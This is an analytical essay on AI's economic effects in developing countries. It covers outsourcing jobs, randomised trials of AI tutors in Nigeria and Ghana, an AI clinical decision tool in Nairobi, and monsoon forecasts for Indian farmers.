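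菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026) reports that the Philippine IT-BPM industry expects revenue of $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising output without additional staff. The low end of the range for 2028 is below that figure, so the industry association evidently thinks revenue could shrink. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that the association's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, described a shift in strategy from adding staff to building AI skills and moving into higher-value work. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, had already noted in July that export revenue was still rising while employment growth slowed.

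Revenue per worker, which was about $21,000 in 2025, gives a rough idea of whether Philippine firms are keeping the gains from AI. If every worker became 15% more productive and prices stayed the same, it would rise to about $24,000. The targets of $42 billion in revenue and 1.97 million jobs imply only $21,300. If revenue reached $45 billion in 2027 with no further hiring, the figure would be about $22,800. These are targets and forecasts, and they cover programming and accounting as well as call centres. Still, they suggest that the industry either expects to pass much of any large gain on to its clients or does not expect a large gain soon.

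### Few jobs but a large share of growth

Exported services employ a small part of the workforce in most poor countries, so even heavy job losses in them would hardly change national employment, though the losses could have a much larger effect on growth. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

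If an economy like Kenya's grows by 5% a year and these services contribute 19% of that growth, they add about 0.95 percentage points. Halving their growth would slow the economy's growth to about 4.5%. That loss of about half a point is more than half of the 0.8 points that AI adds for developing economies in the bank's most optimistic scenario. Yet halving the number of jobs in these services would affect only 1% of workers.

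The Kenyan figures include banks and accountants who mainly serve Kenyans, so they exaggerate the risk to exports. AI could also add to growth while cutting jobs, for example if a Kenyan bank used it to serve more customers with fewer clerks. The 19% shows how much growth depends on these industries, but AI could increase their contribution as well as reduce it.

Losing a few jobs could also matter because they pay relatively well. In South Asia, about 7% of jobs are in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and in which it could readily replace people. The World Bank's 2025 report implies that these jobs account for about 14% of earnings. They are also among the few good jobs open to young graduates. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become regional exporters of services, and youth unemployment in some countries in the region exceeds 25% to 30%. A graduate who can't get a call-centre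 job in Amman may have no similar job to turn to.

The bank also points out that the share of employment in the sectors most exposed to AI rose in low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2023. Almost all of that period was before ChatGPT, so the trend shows that these countries were relying on such sectors for new jobs, not that AI creates them.

### Can exported services still make a country richer?

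Tadepalli (2026), a former development economist who now works on AI safety, writes in *Six takes on AI and global development* that "service-led growth is dead". Service-led growth here means growth based on exports such as call centres and back-office legal work. Tadepalli treats the reasons as obvious and gives no data. The Philippine figures show that the industry was still operating in 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2030, because many contracts last for years and clients need time to test a system before they use it with customers. Half of the chats in the customer-support study were about payroll and taxes or access to accounts, and such common questions are the easiest to automate.

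Tadepalli also argues that this path to growth was always overrated. It looked promising because of India's success and, to a smaller degree, that of the Philippines, which other countries might not have been able to copy. This seems right for much of Africa, where few countries have a comparable number of English-speaking graduates. If so, these countries have lost less to AI than it might appear, because many of them would never have built a large outsourcing industry.

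The economist Dani Rodrik has proposed growth through services sold at home, such as transport and retail, which AI threatens less. Tadepalli doubts that these services can support a whole economy, since a transport industry needs goods to carry and shops need goods to sell. A country can import those goods, but it has to export something else to pay for them.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is much more hopeful about trade. According to the World Bank, it estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, or about 2% a year over 15 years. AI can speed up customs clearance, help firms find foreign customers and translate between them. With good machine translation, a Vietnamese architect could work for a client in Germany without either learning the other's language. Some researchers think this could give countries a new way to develop through services.

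However, the WTO estimate is for the whole world, and a poor country could lose market share while total trade grows. The World Bank expects AI to favour countries with plenty of capital, and perhaps those with many highly skilled workers. Better translation also increases competition. AI that improves an agent's English helps the Philippines hire more widely, but also makes it easier for clients to move the work to a cheaper country.

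Studies of AI's effect on offshoring have so far reached different conclusions. Of those cited by the World Bank, some found that AI increased the work sent to developing countries, others found no measurable effect, and others found that it replaced workers on online platforms. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reported that demand on such platforms had fallen by 20% to 50% for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation. Translation software can therefore take work from freelance translators even as it helps other workers find clients abroad.

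Cheaper communication helps a country export services only while foreign clients still want a person to do the work. They are more likely to want a person to design a building than to reset a password, because someone has to check the design against local building rules and take responsibility for it. The outlook is therefore better for India, which already has many experienced engineers and accountants, than for a country that hoped to start with call centres and use them to train its workforce.

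## AI tutors in Nigeria and Ghana

AI could also raise incomes slowly, by helping schools produce more skilled workers. The best-known evidence comes from two trials in West Africa. BusinessDay reported that Nigerian students who used a chatbot after school made "years' worth of academic progress in just weeks". In Ghana, a maths tutor on WhatsApp seemed to add about a year of learning for $5 a pupil. Both tools probably helped, but the gains look large when measured in years of schooling partly because ordinary schools teach so little in a year. Nobody has yet observed any effect on earnings.

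### The after-school programme in Benin City

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The World Bank team chose schools with computer labs and invited the whole year group to volunteer. About half did. The team used a lottery to offer 657 of the volunteers a place in the programme, and 671 did not get one.

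Students with places could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers, who had three days of training, started each session with a prompt on a topic from the English curriculum. The prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers. Teachers then walked around keeping pairs on task, but did not teach the topic themselves. Average attendance was 72%, or about 13 hours per student. The control group had its normal lessons and no after-school sessions.

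Students with places in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a written test of English, AI and basic digital skills at the end. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year, the gain was 0.21. The programme cost about $48 per student, not counting electricity or school buildings.

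The result depends heavily on one large school. Without it, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only weakly significant. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, which would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't by itself halve it.

Only 64% of the lottery's winners and 50% of its losers took the final test. Adjusting for the kinds of students who were missing lowers the gain to 0.19 standard deviations in English and 0.13 on the school exam. The researchers also calculated a worst and a best case for English, 0.20 and 0.24. That range looks too narrow. The method usually drops the best or worst scores from the group with better turnout until the turnout rates match. Here that would remove about a fifth of the winners who took the test, which would shift their average by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

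Other problems probably made the measured gain too small. Some teachers let control students into the sessions, and many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. In a World Bank review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code and reproduced every result. This checks the calculations, but it doesn't show whether a second trial would find the same gain.

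### A maths tutor on WhatsApp

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori, a tutor built by the school network Rising Academies. Rori is closer to older educational software than Copilot is, because it takes pupils through a set curriculum of more than 500 short lessons and gives a pupil who gets stuck a hint and then a worked solution. It uses language models to let pupils reply in their own words.

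The researchers randomly divided 11 of the network's Ghanaian schools into two groups. From February to August 2023, pupils at five schools used Rori on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Teachers were there only to fix technical problems. Pupils at the other six had study hall without Rori. Both groups had the same maths lessons, but the Rori group probably spent more time on maths, since pupils could use study hall for any subject.

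Of the 637 pupils who took a 35-question test at the start, 477 took it again at the end. The control group improved by 2.1 questions and the Rori group by 5.1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The paper gives no figures on how often pupils attended or used Rori. Rori's $5 is the yearly cost of adding one more pupil, so it isn't comparable with Nigeria's $48, which includes developing the materials. Adding one more pupil to the Nigerian programme costs $9 for six weeks.

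Henkel and colleagues calculated the margin of error as if they had assigned each pupil separately, although they assigned whole schools. An excellent new maths teacher at one of the five schools, for example, could have raised the scores of all its pupils. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress was between schools, the margin of error would be more than twice as wide, and the gain would be barely distinguishable from zero. Also, 30% of pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. One of the researchers worked for Rising Academies, which runs the schools and makes Rori.

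### From standard deviations to years

The conversion into years of learning is a single division:

years of learning = effect ÷ standard deviations gained in an ordinary school year

In low- and middle-income countries, a year of school raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, according to World Bank research described in the LessWrong post *five recent ai tutoring studies*. The table also shows the same effects for a hypothetical school system in which a year of school adds 0.40 standard deviations.

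| Result | Effect | Years at 0.21 a year | Years at 0.15 a year | Years at 0.40 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria, whole test | 0.31 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria, English | 0.24 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Nigeria, school exam | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Ghana, maths | 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Researchers convert a test-score gain into years of schooling by dividing it by the amount students normally learn in a year, so the same gain equals more years where schools teach less. De Simone and colleagues report gains of 1.5 years for English and 2 years for the whole test, which implies that they assumed students normally learn about 0.16 standard deviations a year. The 2-year figure is harder to defend because the whole test also covers knowledge of AI, which students should gain from six weeks of using a chatbot.

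The Nigerian students also did not cover two years of the curriculum in six weeks. The test's English questions were on the part of the curriculum for those six weeks, whereas the yearly gains used for comparison are in general literacy, which is harder to raise. The school exam was broader, so it is a better guide.

Henkel and colleagues got "an extra year" by comparing the two groups directly. The Rori pupils' extra 3.0 questions were 1.4 times the control group's gain over about seven months, or roughly ten months of normal progress. The standard conversion would have given about two years.

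De Simone and colleagues also convert the English gain into years of schooling in a high-performing system. The gain equals 0.3 of a year if the effect lasts one year, and 0.9 of a year if it lasts for the three years the students have left at school.

### Separating the AI from the extra lessons

The Nigerian trial measured the effect of a whole programme, which gave students 13 more hours of English than the control group, as well as a computer, a partner, a lesson plan and a teacher's attention. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains the gain, because human tutoring does little outside small groups. But an earlier after-school programme in India, which they cite, raised Hindi scores by 0.23 standard deviations in four and a half months using software without generative AI. A third group with the same rooms, hours and teachers but no chatbot would have shown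 how much Copilot added.

In a newer trial in Sierra Leone, lesson time did not differ between the groups. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their normal maths lessons for eight weeks, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other pupils, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes Gemini, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers and worked in pairs, so the AI may not account for the whole gain.

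In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more. The Sierra Leone estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average. Older teaching software tended to help weaker pupils most, according to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, an overview by a research network that runs randomised trials. The difference may be due to reading, because a chatbot's user has to read explanations and put questions into words, while older programs can choose an exercise for the pupil. If so, a written tutor will do least for the many children in the region who can't read a simple text.

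### Larger and longer trials

De Simone and colleagues found that each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the 72 sessions in a school year, they projected a gain of 2.2 standard deviations, or 1.2 if students attended half the time. The projection assumes that later sessions help as much as early ones, but the trial had only twelve sessions, so it couldn't test this over a full year.

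The longest trial so far, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found a far smaller effect. It followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen students had access to the AI tutor Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions and gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as students gain from the same exercises without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. American schools differ from Nigerian ones, but this result suggests that a better model would not help much if students don't use it. In Benin City, by contrast, the purpose of the session was to use the chatbot, and a teacher was watching.

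The World Bank combined 17 estimates from six studies of AI tutoring and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations.

| Country | Programme | Effects in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghana | Rori, maths | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | Copilot, after school | 0.31 on the whole test, 0.21 on the school exam |
| United States | AI tutoring in reading and vocabulary | −0.01 to 0.55 |
| United States | Saga, human tutors alternating with software | 0.04 to 0.20 |
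| China | Reading chatbot | 0.19 for words, −0.06 for understanding stories |
| Türkiye | GPT-4 in maths | −0.05 with safeguards, −0.09 without |

Ten of the 17 estimates come from the two American programmes, which predate ChatGPT, so the average is a poor measure of what today's chatbots do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, averaged 14 newer studies and got 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Results from small studies vary widely. In *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of generative AI in maths, the effect was −0.40 in a study of 86 pupils and 1.56 in one of 60, compared with 0.15 in a study of 1,628. The World Bank warns that small pilots may overstate the average effect.

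Neither West African trial has had a large replication yet. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned study of Rori in 45 Ghanaian schools with about 8,100 pupils. J-PAL says an earlier pilot showed that the approach was feasible, but does not report a learning gain. Trials of other maths chatbots are under way in Jordan and the Philippines. Until these studies have results, a ministry planning a national programme would be safer assuming a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 than one of 0.3.

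### When students let the AI do the work

Practice with AI can leave students worse off once they lose access to it. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students an ordinary chatbot and others a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Both groups did better while they had the AI. When they took an exam without it, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI. The version with hints largely prevented this.

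A study of Chinese secondary students, summarised by Contractor and Reyes, suggests why. AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as those without it.

Off-the-shelf chatbots don't always harm learning, though. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. About 70% of those students did. On a test without AI a week later, the group allowed AI still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the group that wasn't, but the difference was only weakly significant. The few students who had asked AI to write for them handed in much better first essays, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

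The Nigerian prompts and supervision were meant to prevent this kind of shortcut, and students took the final test on paper, so the measured gain doesn't depend on having a chatbot available. The trial provides little evidence about students who use AI alone at home, who are likely to outnumber those in supervised programmes. A country could therefore run a successful tutoring scheme while unsupervised use of AI for homework lowered its average scores.

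### Low cost

The strongest reason for optimism is the low price. In Nigeria, raising English scores by a tenth of a standard deviation cost about $20 per student. With Rori, a gain of the same size cost about $1.40, and would still cost about $7 if Rori's true effect were only a fifth of the measured one. Even the small gain found in Tennessee could be worth the money at that price, although exercises without AI might work as well and cost less.

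The Nigerian gain also compares well with other programmes. De Simone and colleagues cite a review that found a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations in randomised education trials in low- and middle-income countries, and they place their own result above about 80% of those trials. Their result for language alone is near the 70th percentile. But many of those trials were larger, and effects tend to shrink as programmes grow. The low cost also depends on equipment that many schools lack, since the Nigerian team selected schools that already had computer labs. Rori needs only basic phones and a weak data connection, so it would be easier to extend to poorer schools.

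### From test scores to wages and GDP

De Simone and colleagues estimate that the programme returns $161 to $260 for every dollar spent. They had no Nigerian data on how much wages rise with skills, so they used a Kenyan figure, which implies that the gain in English would raise wages by 14%. They applied this 14% to labour's share of Nigeria's income per person ($6,020), which gives $392 to $630 a year, depending on the share used. Over a 40-year career, with future income discounted at 3% a year, the gain comes to $7,767 to $12,517, which they divided by the $48 cost.

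The two figures in that division are in different units. The $6,020 is adjusted for Nigeria's low prices, while the $48 is a cost in naira converted at the market exchange rate. If Nigerian incomes are about four times as high in price-adjusted dollars as at the exchange rate, the return falls to roughly $40 to $65 per dollar. That would still be excellent, but it assumes that the whole gain in English lasts for 45 years. If half of the gain faded, the return would halve.

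Researchers have observed only the first step from tutoring to national income, which is higher test scores at or soon after the end of the programme. They have not published results from later tests in either West African trial. The Nigerian students are now about 17 or 18, so it will be years before anyone can compare their earnings. Even if they earn more, GDP would not rise by the same amount if better English mainly helped them win jobs that others would have had.

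Even if every step held, the effect on GDP would come slowly. Suppose a programme reached a tenth of a country's 15-year-olds every year, and each earned 14% more from age 20 to 60. After ten years, only five cohorts would have started work, and one worker in 80 would have had the tutoring. If labour receives 60% of national income, GDP would be about 0.1% higher. The gain would take 45 years to reach its full size of about 0.8%.

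## AI advice in clinics and on farms

Advice to a nurse or a farmer can bring gains within days or a single season if a lack of good information is holding them back. An AI tutor takes longer to raise national income, because its pupils must first grow up and find work. In a large Kenyan trial, an AI tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not clearly change how patients fared. In India, farmers who received a monsoon forecast changed how much they planted and seem to have eaten better, but the forecast came from a statistical method, not AI.

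### When information is the shortage

How much better advice helps depends on whether information is the binding constraint, the shortage that limits the outcome. Suppose 100 people with malaria visit a clinic in a month. The nurse recognises the disease in 60 of them, and the pharmacy has drugs for 50. In the strictest case:

people treated = the smaller of (people diagnosed, courses of drugs)

If a clinic correctly diagnoses 60 patients but its pharmacy has only 50 courses of drugs, an AI tool that raises correct diagnoses to 90 leaves the number treated at 50. If the pharmacy had 80 courses, the tool would raise the number treated from 60 to 80, and the drug supply would then limit treatment.

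Real shortages are usually less rigid. Better diagnosis can ease a shortage of malaria drugs, because a nurse who stops giving them to people with other illnesses has more left for those who need them. In other places, the pharmacy may have plenty of drugs that only half the patients can afford. If the tool raises the number of people diagnosed there from 60 to 90, the number treated rises from 30 to 45, so 30 extra diagnoses lead to only 15 extra treatments.

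Researchers can test whether a lack of information is the problem by giving people better information and nothing else, then checking whether the outcome changes. Few researchers test medical AI this way. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

One exception is the research at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must look at a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it.

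*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had given the tool to about half its clinicians. Independent physicians who reviewed records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

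The study's figures imply that the reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits where clinicians did not have the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet fewer than 5% of patients reported still feeling unwell. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so a large fall in errors may hardly affect how patients feel a week or two later. Some of the fall may reflect fuller notes, because the physicians judged care from the records and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. Seven of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

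Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test at Penda between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which patients' clinicians had used the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

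Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. However, random assignment left the two groups unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

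The trial did not rule out a benefit either. Failures ran at about 20 per 1,000, so preventing five per 1,000 would cut them by a quarter. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. They estimate that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

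The evidence on the quality of care is stronger. Reviewers rated 2,000 records, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this result in its headline. But the trial found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how they managed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

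Part of the reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the tool. Of 1,000 red alerts the physicians reviewed, they judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. For many patients, then, officers' willingness to act on advice may have limited the benefit more than a lack of advice did. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often the tool gave a green signal to a mistake.

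Penda was also an unusually hard place to show an improvement. Before it used AI, it had added simple reminders to its record system and made other improvements, and within a year its adherence to clinical guidelines had risen from the national level of 40% to over 90%. A rural public clinic would have more mistakes to correct, but it would also be more likely to lack the computers, laboratory tests and drugs clinicians need to act on a correction.

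A 14-day follow-up can miss the cases where the tool helps most. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who otherwise "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication. If Njeri had missed the defect, the infant might have seemed well for two more weeks, and the trial would then have recorded a success. The child may still need an operation, so the full benefit also depends on access to a surgeon.

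In an analysis added after the trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient and that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. That is a net saving of 11 cents per patient before the cost of software, training and support. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not save time and officers could not see more patients.

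### Advice sent to mothers

PROMPTS, Jacaranda Health's text-message service in Kenya, advises patients directly. According to IPA's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, it sends pregnant women and new mothers information and appointment reminders, and a helpdesk sorts their questions by urgency and answers them. Only slightly more than half of women get any postnatal care. Reminders can help women who don't know they should go, but not those who can't afford the journey.

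Researchers tested PROMPTS at 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties, with 6,139 pregnant women. They offered the service at half of the facilities, and about 85% of the women there said they had signed up. The trial covered the messages and reminders as well as the helpdesk, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. The researchers measured outcomes through phone surveys on topics such as women's knowledge, their preparations for the birth and the care they received. Such surveys can show whether advice changes what women do, but detecting a fall in deaths would take a much larger study.

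PROMPTS had enrolled over 750,000 women at the time of the trial and has now reached more than 2.77 million mothers and newborns, according to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*. Jacaranda's adapted language model now powers the helpdesk. A text-message service can thus reach women on a national scale, which few AI tools in poor countries have done.

### Accuracy lost on the way to the clinic

AI Consult works from notes that a clinician types, and its instructions include a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines. Tools that interpret images depend much more on the equipment and on whose images the developers used for training. Under Development gives several examples of tools that did badly in new settings. A tuberculosis model flagged only about 25% of the abnormal chest X-rays in a South African screening study. The developers of a skin-disease app reported about 70% accuracy on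 images of mostly light skin. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample.

A forecaster who applied the developers' 70% to Uganda would therefore expect about four times as many correct diagnoses as the app would make there. The cause of the drop is less certain than its size, because Ugandan patients had a different mix of diseases as well as darker skin, and either could have made the app less accurate. The tuberculosis figure is also hard to interpret, because an X-ray can be abnormal for other reasons, and a model built to find tuberculosis might correctly leave some of those images unflagged.

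More recent models can have the same problem with diseases that are rare in their training data. Under Development reports that models from 2025 scored under 20% on a West African collection of cases of diseases such as leprosy, yaws and Buruli ulcer. Developers can improve such scores by training on local cases, but they need records of them. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, 5% kept patient records digitally and more than half used paper.

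A tool can also fail by giving no answer. The screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected over a fifth of nurses' images, and patients whose images are rejected may have to return or travel to a specialist. An accuracy score that leaves out rejected images would not reflect these extra trips.

### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana get about 80% of the year's rain during the monsoon, and they must decide how much to plant before they know when it will start. When the monsoon is three weeks late, rice yields fall by about 2% to 3% and cotton yields by 5% to 9%. The main public forecast is for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, which is almost no guide to when it will arrive elsewhere. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, farmers would hear that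 the monsoon had reached Kerala and often wait to act until it reached them. By then it can be too late to change crops.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested whether a better forecast would help. In 2022 they randomly chose 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to get nothing. The Potsdam Institute in Germany made the forecast from statistical warning signs in climate data from the preceding months. The forecast comes out about 40 days before the rains and was right 73% of the time when tested on the years 1965 to 2015. A well-known crop research institute helped deliver it, which gave farmers a reason to trust it.

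The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. An earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (2025), reports the effects on each group, compared with farmers who had similar expectations but received no forecast.

| Outcome | Farmers who had expected early rain | Farmers who had expected late rain |
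| --- | --- | --- |
| Land planted | −22% | +21% (weakly significant) |
| Spending on the farm | −10% (not significant) | +31% |
| Harvest | −25% | +22% (not significant) |
| Farm profit | −40% (weakly significant) | −6% (not significant) |

Farmers who had expected late rain also became 33% more likely to plant a cash crop such as cotton. Those who had expected an average monsoon did not change their plans, as one would hope. The other two groups responded in opposite ways, which is the most convincing result of the trial because it shows that farmers understood and used the forecast, instead of simply working harder because someone had visited.

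The effects on income are much less clear. Among farmers who had expected early rain, farm profits fell by $400, while profits from other businesses rose by $80. Among farmers who had expected late rain, both kinds of profit fell slightly. Floods in July 2022 affected more than half of the sample, and farmers who had planted more valuable crops lost more of them. Among farmers who were not flooded, profits moved in the same direction as investment, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

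Despite the lower profits, food consumption per person was 7% higher in the villages with the forecast (p = 0.04). Farmers may have needed less of their income for other purposes. In the first version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (2024), farmers who received bad news had halved their debts. But that version reported consumption separately for each group and found only small, insignificant changes, in opposite directions. The 7% comes from later versions, which combine all farmers. Forecasts probably do change planting, but the improvement in living standards needs to be confirmed in another season.

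### What AI adds to the forecast

In 2025 the Indian government sent forecasts made partly with AI to 38 million farmers in 13 states. To help choose which AI weather models to use, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues had tested six of them on past monsoons (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models predicted the start of the local rains in central India about two days more accurately than the average date from past years did. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as the average date or worse.

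The average date is too easy to beat, however, because farmers know more than that. A farmer who is still waiting at the end of June knows that the rains haven't come yet and must arrive soon. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, therefore built a model of what a well-informed farmer would expect:

chance that the rains start next week, if they haven't yet = share of years in which they start that week ÷ share of years in which they start after today

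In one part of India, the rains start in the week after 26 June in 9% of years, and at any time after 26 June in just over 21%. For a farmer still waiting for the rains on that date, the chance that they will start in the coming week is therefore 42%, not 9%.

Beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this calculation. Aitken and colleagues combined two of them, from Google and a European weather centre, with the farmer model, which uses 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The combination gives more weight to an AI prediction of rain at times of year when early showers usually develop into the monsoon. For forecasts one week ahead, its error, measured as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was about 15% lower than the farmer model's. The improvement was smaller for longer-range forecasts but lasted up to four weeks ahead.

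AI makes forecasts over a few weeks moderately more accurate, but its larger advantage may be its low cost. Conventional forecasting requires supercomputers, and Masiwal and colleagues note that in some low-income countries, next-day forecasts have been less accurate than week-ahead forecasts in rich countries. Many AI models are free to download and need far less computing power, so a weather service in a poor country could run them itself. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

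### From 250 villages to 38 million farmers

The 2025 season was a good test of the forecasts. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Farmers who planted after the first showers risked losing their seedlings in the dry spell. The forecasts predicted the pause, but each covered an area roughly 200 kilometres across, and in 7 of the 28 areas the rains had started before the first message went out.

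Nobody has shown how much the messages helped. Agri Times reports that 31% to 52% of farmers surveyed by phone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions, but some would probably have done so anyway, since farmers watch the sky and talk to their neighbours. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India Kharif 2025*, a registry entry for research on the programme, also lists phone surveys as a data source, along with partners' records.

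The Telangana trial is only a rough guide to the 2025 national programme, which reached far more people but is likely to have a smaller effect per farmer. Farmers in the trial were told the forecast in person about 40 days ahead, while the national programme sent text messages with forecasts for at most four weeks ahead. Burlig and colleagues also left out heavily irrigated villages, where farmers have less use for a forecast.

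Some reports credit AI with more than the trial by Burlig and colleagues can support. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites a World Bank report for the claim that AI forecasts let small farmers in the state save up to $560. If the figure comes from that trial, it shows the value of a good forecast but not what AI contributed.

Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't show whether a forecast is valuable. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a warning may harvest less in most years but avoid ruin in a bad one. They propose checking instead whether farmers change their decisions. This is a sensible test of whether farmers find a forecast useful, provided the forecast is accurate and they understand it. A government that wants to know the effect on harvests still needs to measure them over enough seasons to include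 good and bad ones.

The low cost makes such programmes worth trying even if the gains are small. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer. If one farmer in 100 gained $60, the total gain would equal the programme's cost.

### Farm chatbots

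Forecasts give farmers information that nobody in the village has, while chatbots mostly pass on what agronomists already know, such as how to treat a pest or when to apply fertiliser. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes tools that give such advice in local languages on basic smartphones, and says digital tools have helped improve farm productivity. Ease of use is an advantage where a government adviser rarely visits, but it isn't evidence that the tools increase harvests.

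Where no trial has measured a chatbot's effect on harvests, older advice programmes are the best guide. Under Development cites a review of randomised trials in which such programmes often taught farmers new practices and sometimes persuaded farmers to adopt them, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. A chatbot may do better because it answers the farmer's own question on the day it arises, or worse because the farmer can't show it the whole field and may have less reason to trust it than to trust a person.

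### Drugs, surgeons, credit and markets

"Under Development" argues that better advice often fails because something else is missing. Farmers may know which fertiliser to use but have no credit to buy it, or no market for a larger harvest. A scan may reveal a tumour where chemotherapy drugs are scarce. About 90% of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with 40% in South Africa, and according to the essay, earlier detection by AI would probably do little to close the gap.

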